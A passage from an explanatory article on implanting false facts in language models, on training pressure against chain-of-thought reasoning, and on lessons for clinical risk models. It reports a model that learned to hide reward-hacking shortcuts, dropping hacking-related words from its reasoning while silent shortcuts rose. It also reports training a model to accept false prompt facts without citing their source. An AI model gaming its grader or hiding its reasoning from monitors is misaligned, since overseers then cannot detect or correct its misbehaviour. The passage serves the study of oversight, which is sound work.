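Teaching a model with synthetic documents requires a new round of training for every set of facts. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model that would accept any fact placed in a marked part of its prompt. They trained their main model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by the fact it was about.

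An answer counted as a success only if it followed the fact without mentioning the prompt as the source. On simple questions about facts that had not appeared in training, the original model succeeded 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. In harder tests that required reasoning from the fact, the trained model did nearly as well as models trained separately on each fact, except on events that happened after its training data ended. It abandoned the fact more easily when a user challenged it.

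The model still sometimes wrote that "the provided facts" supported an answer. Sutradhar and Roger therefore added another stage of training that rewarded it for following the fact without naming the source in its answer or written reasoning. The success rate rose, but they warn that the measure had become harder to trust, because they had trained the model on almost the same thing they were measuring. The model might have absorbed the facts more deeply or only stopped mentioning where they came from.

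To help decide, they decoded the model's activations into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". The original model produced many of these terms when it read a false fact. The trained model produced about as few for a false fact as for a true one, both before and after the extra stage. This suggests that the training did more than change the wording, but the evidence comes from one kind of measurement on a small model.

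### Training on written reasoning

In October 2026, Google reported a case in which training changed what a model wrote without improving its behaviour. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch misbehaviour such as reward hacking, which means getting a good grade through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. In the training run Google analysed, the grader could see the written reasoning, so training put direct pressure on it.

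According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training. Meanwhile, signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and their number grew at the same rate as the signs of them, by 26%. About 89 of the original shortcuts would have been openly discussed and 11 silent. By the end, 80 of the 126 shortcuts would have been discussed and 46 silent. Anyone tracking the vocabulary would have seen a 61% improvement, even though the number of silent shortcuts had roughly quadrupled.

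This was a small run that didn't contribute to any released model. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the vocabulary stayed about the same, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the drop. The quoted passage includes no such comparison for the shortcuts, so they might have increased without the pressure too.

A developer can also accidentally apply training pressure to a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought, or CoT). *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes several such incidents at Anthropic. Redwood argues that the incidents give a misleading picture of how well current models behave, and that later models could inherit the problem if developers train them on the affected reasoning. It adds that Anthropic doesn't rely much on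 such reasoning in its own risk assessment.

### What carries over to clinical models

A hospital could make the same mistake by training a model on doctors' reactions to its explanations. Suppose a language model reads a patient's notes, gives a risk score and writes a short justification. Doctors reject any justification that cites asthma as a reason for low risk, and the hospital trains the model on their ratings. The model could learn to cite the patient's age or normal blood pressure instead, while still giving the same low score. The doctors would then lose the clue that led people to the asthma problem. Pazzani's neurologists, who preferred rules that agreed with what they already believed, might well have approved of such explanations.

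Clinical models are in one respect easier to check than the models in Google's case, because anyone can compare two risk scores, while a shortcut in a program may be hard to find. A tester can submit the same notes with and without asthma and compare the scores. Because the model may have learned the pattern from related words, the tester should also change mentions of inhalers and wheezing, separately and together. If the score still falls with asthma, the correction has failed, regardless of the explanation.

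The tests of implanted facts suggest checking more than the score. If the same model is also used to recommend how soon to see a patient again or whether to call a specialist, an edit could change its statements about asthma but not these recommendations, just as the edit in the test by Hase and colleagues left the woman's occupation unchanged. The tester should also vary the wording, since the answers from the model with the false law of gravity depended on how the researchers asked.

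For a network whose inputs are a few dozen recorded findings, these methods are mostly unnecessary. The developer can build it to be monotone in asthma, which guarantees the direction of the effect for every patient, whereas SHIFT and synthetic documents can only be shown to work on the cases somebody tested. Editing features makes more sense for networks that read notes or images, where asthma has no input of its own. Even there, an autoencoder works with only one network, so a hospital that switched language models would need a new autoencoder and would have to judge the features again.

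The biggest difference is that the alignment researchers knew the right answers, such as that gender doesn't make someone a nurse and that cakes bake at 350°F, so they could measure how close each edit came to them. A tester can use pairs of notes to check whether a hospital's network now handles asthma as the doctors wanted. The hospital would still need evidence about how asthmatics fare without intensive care to find out whether the doctors were right.
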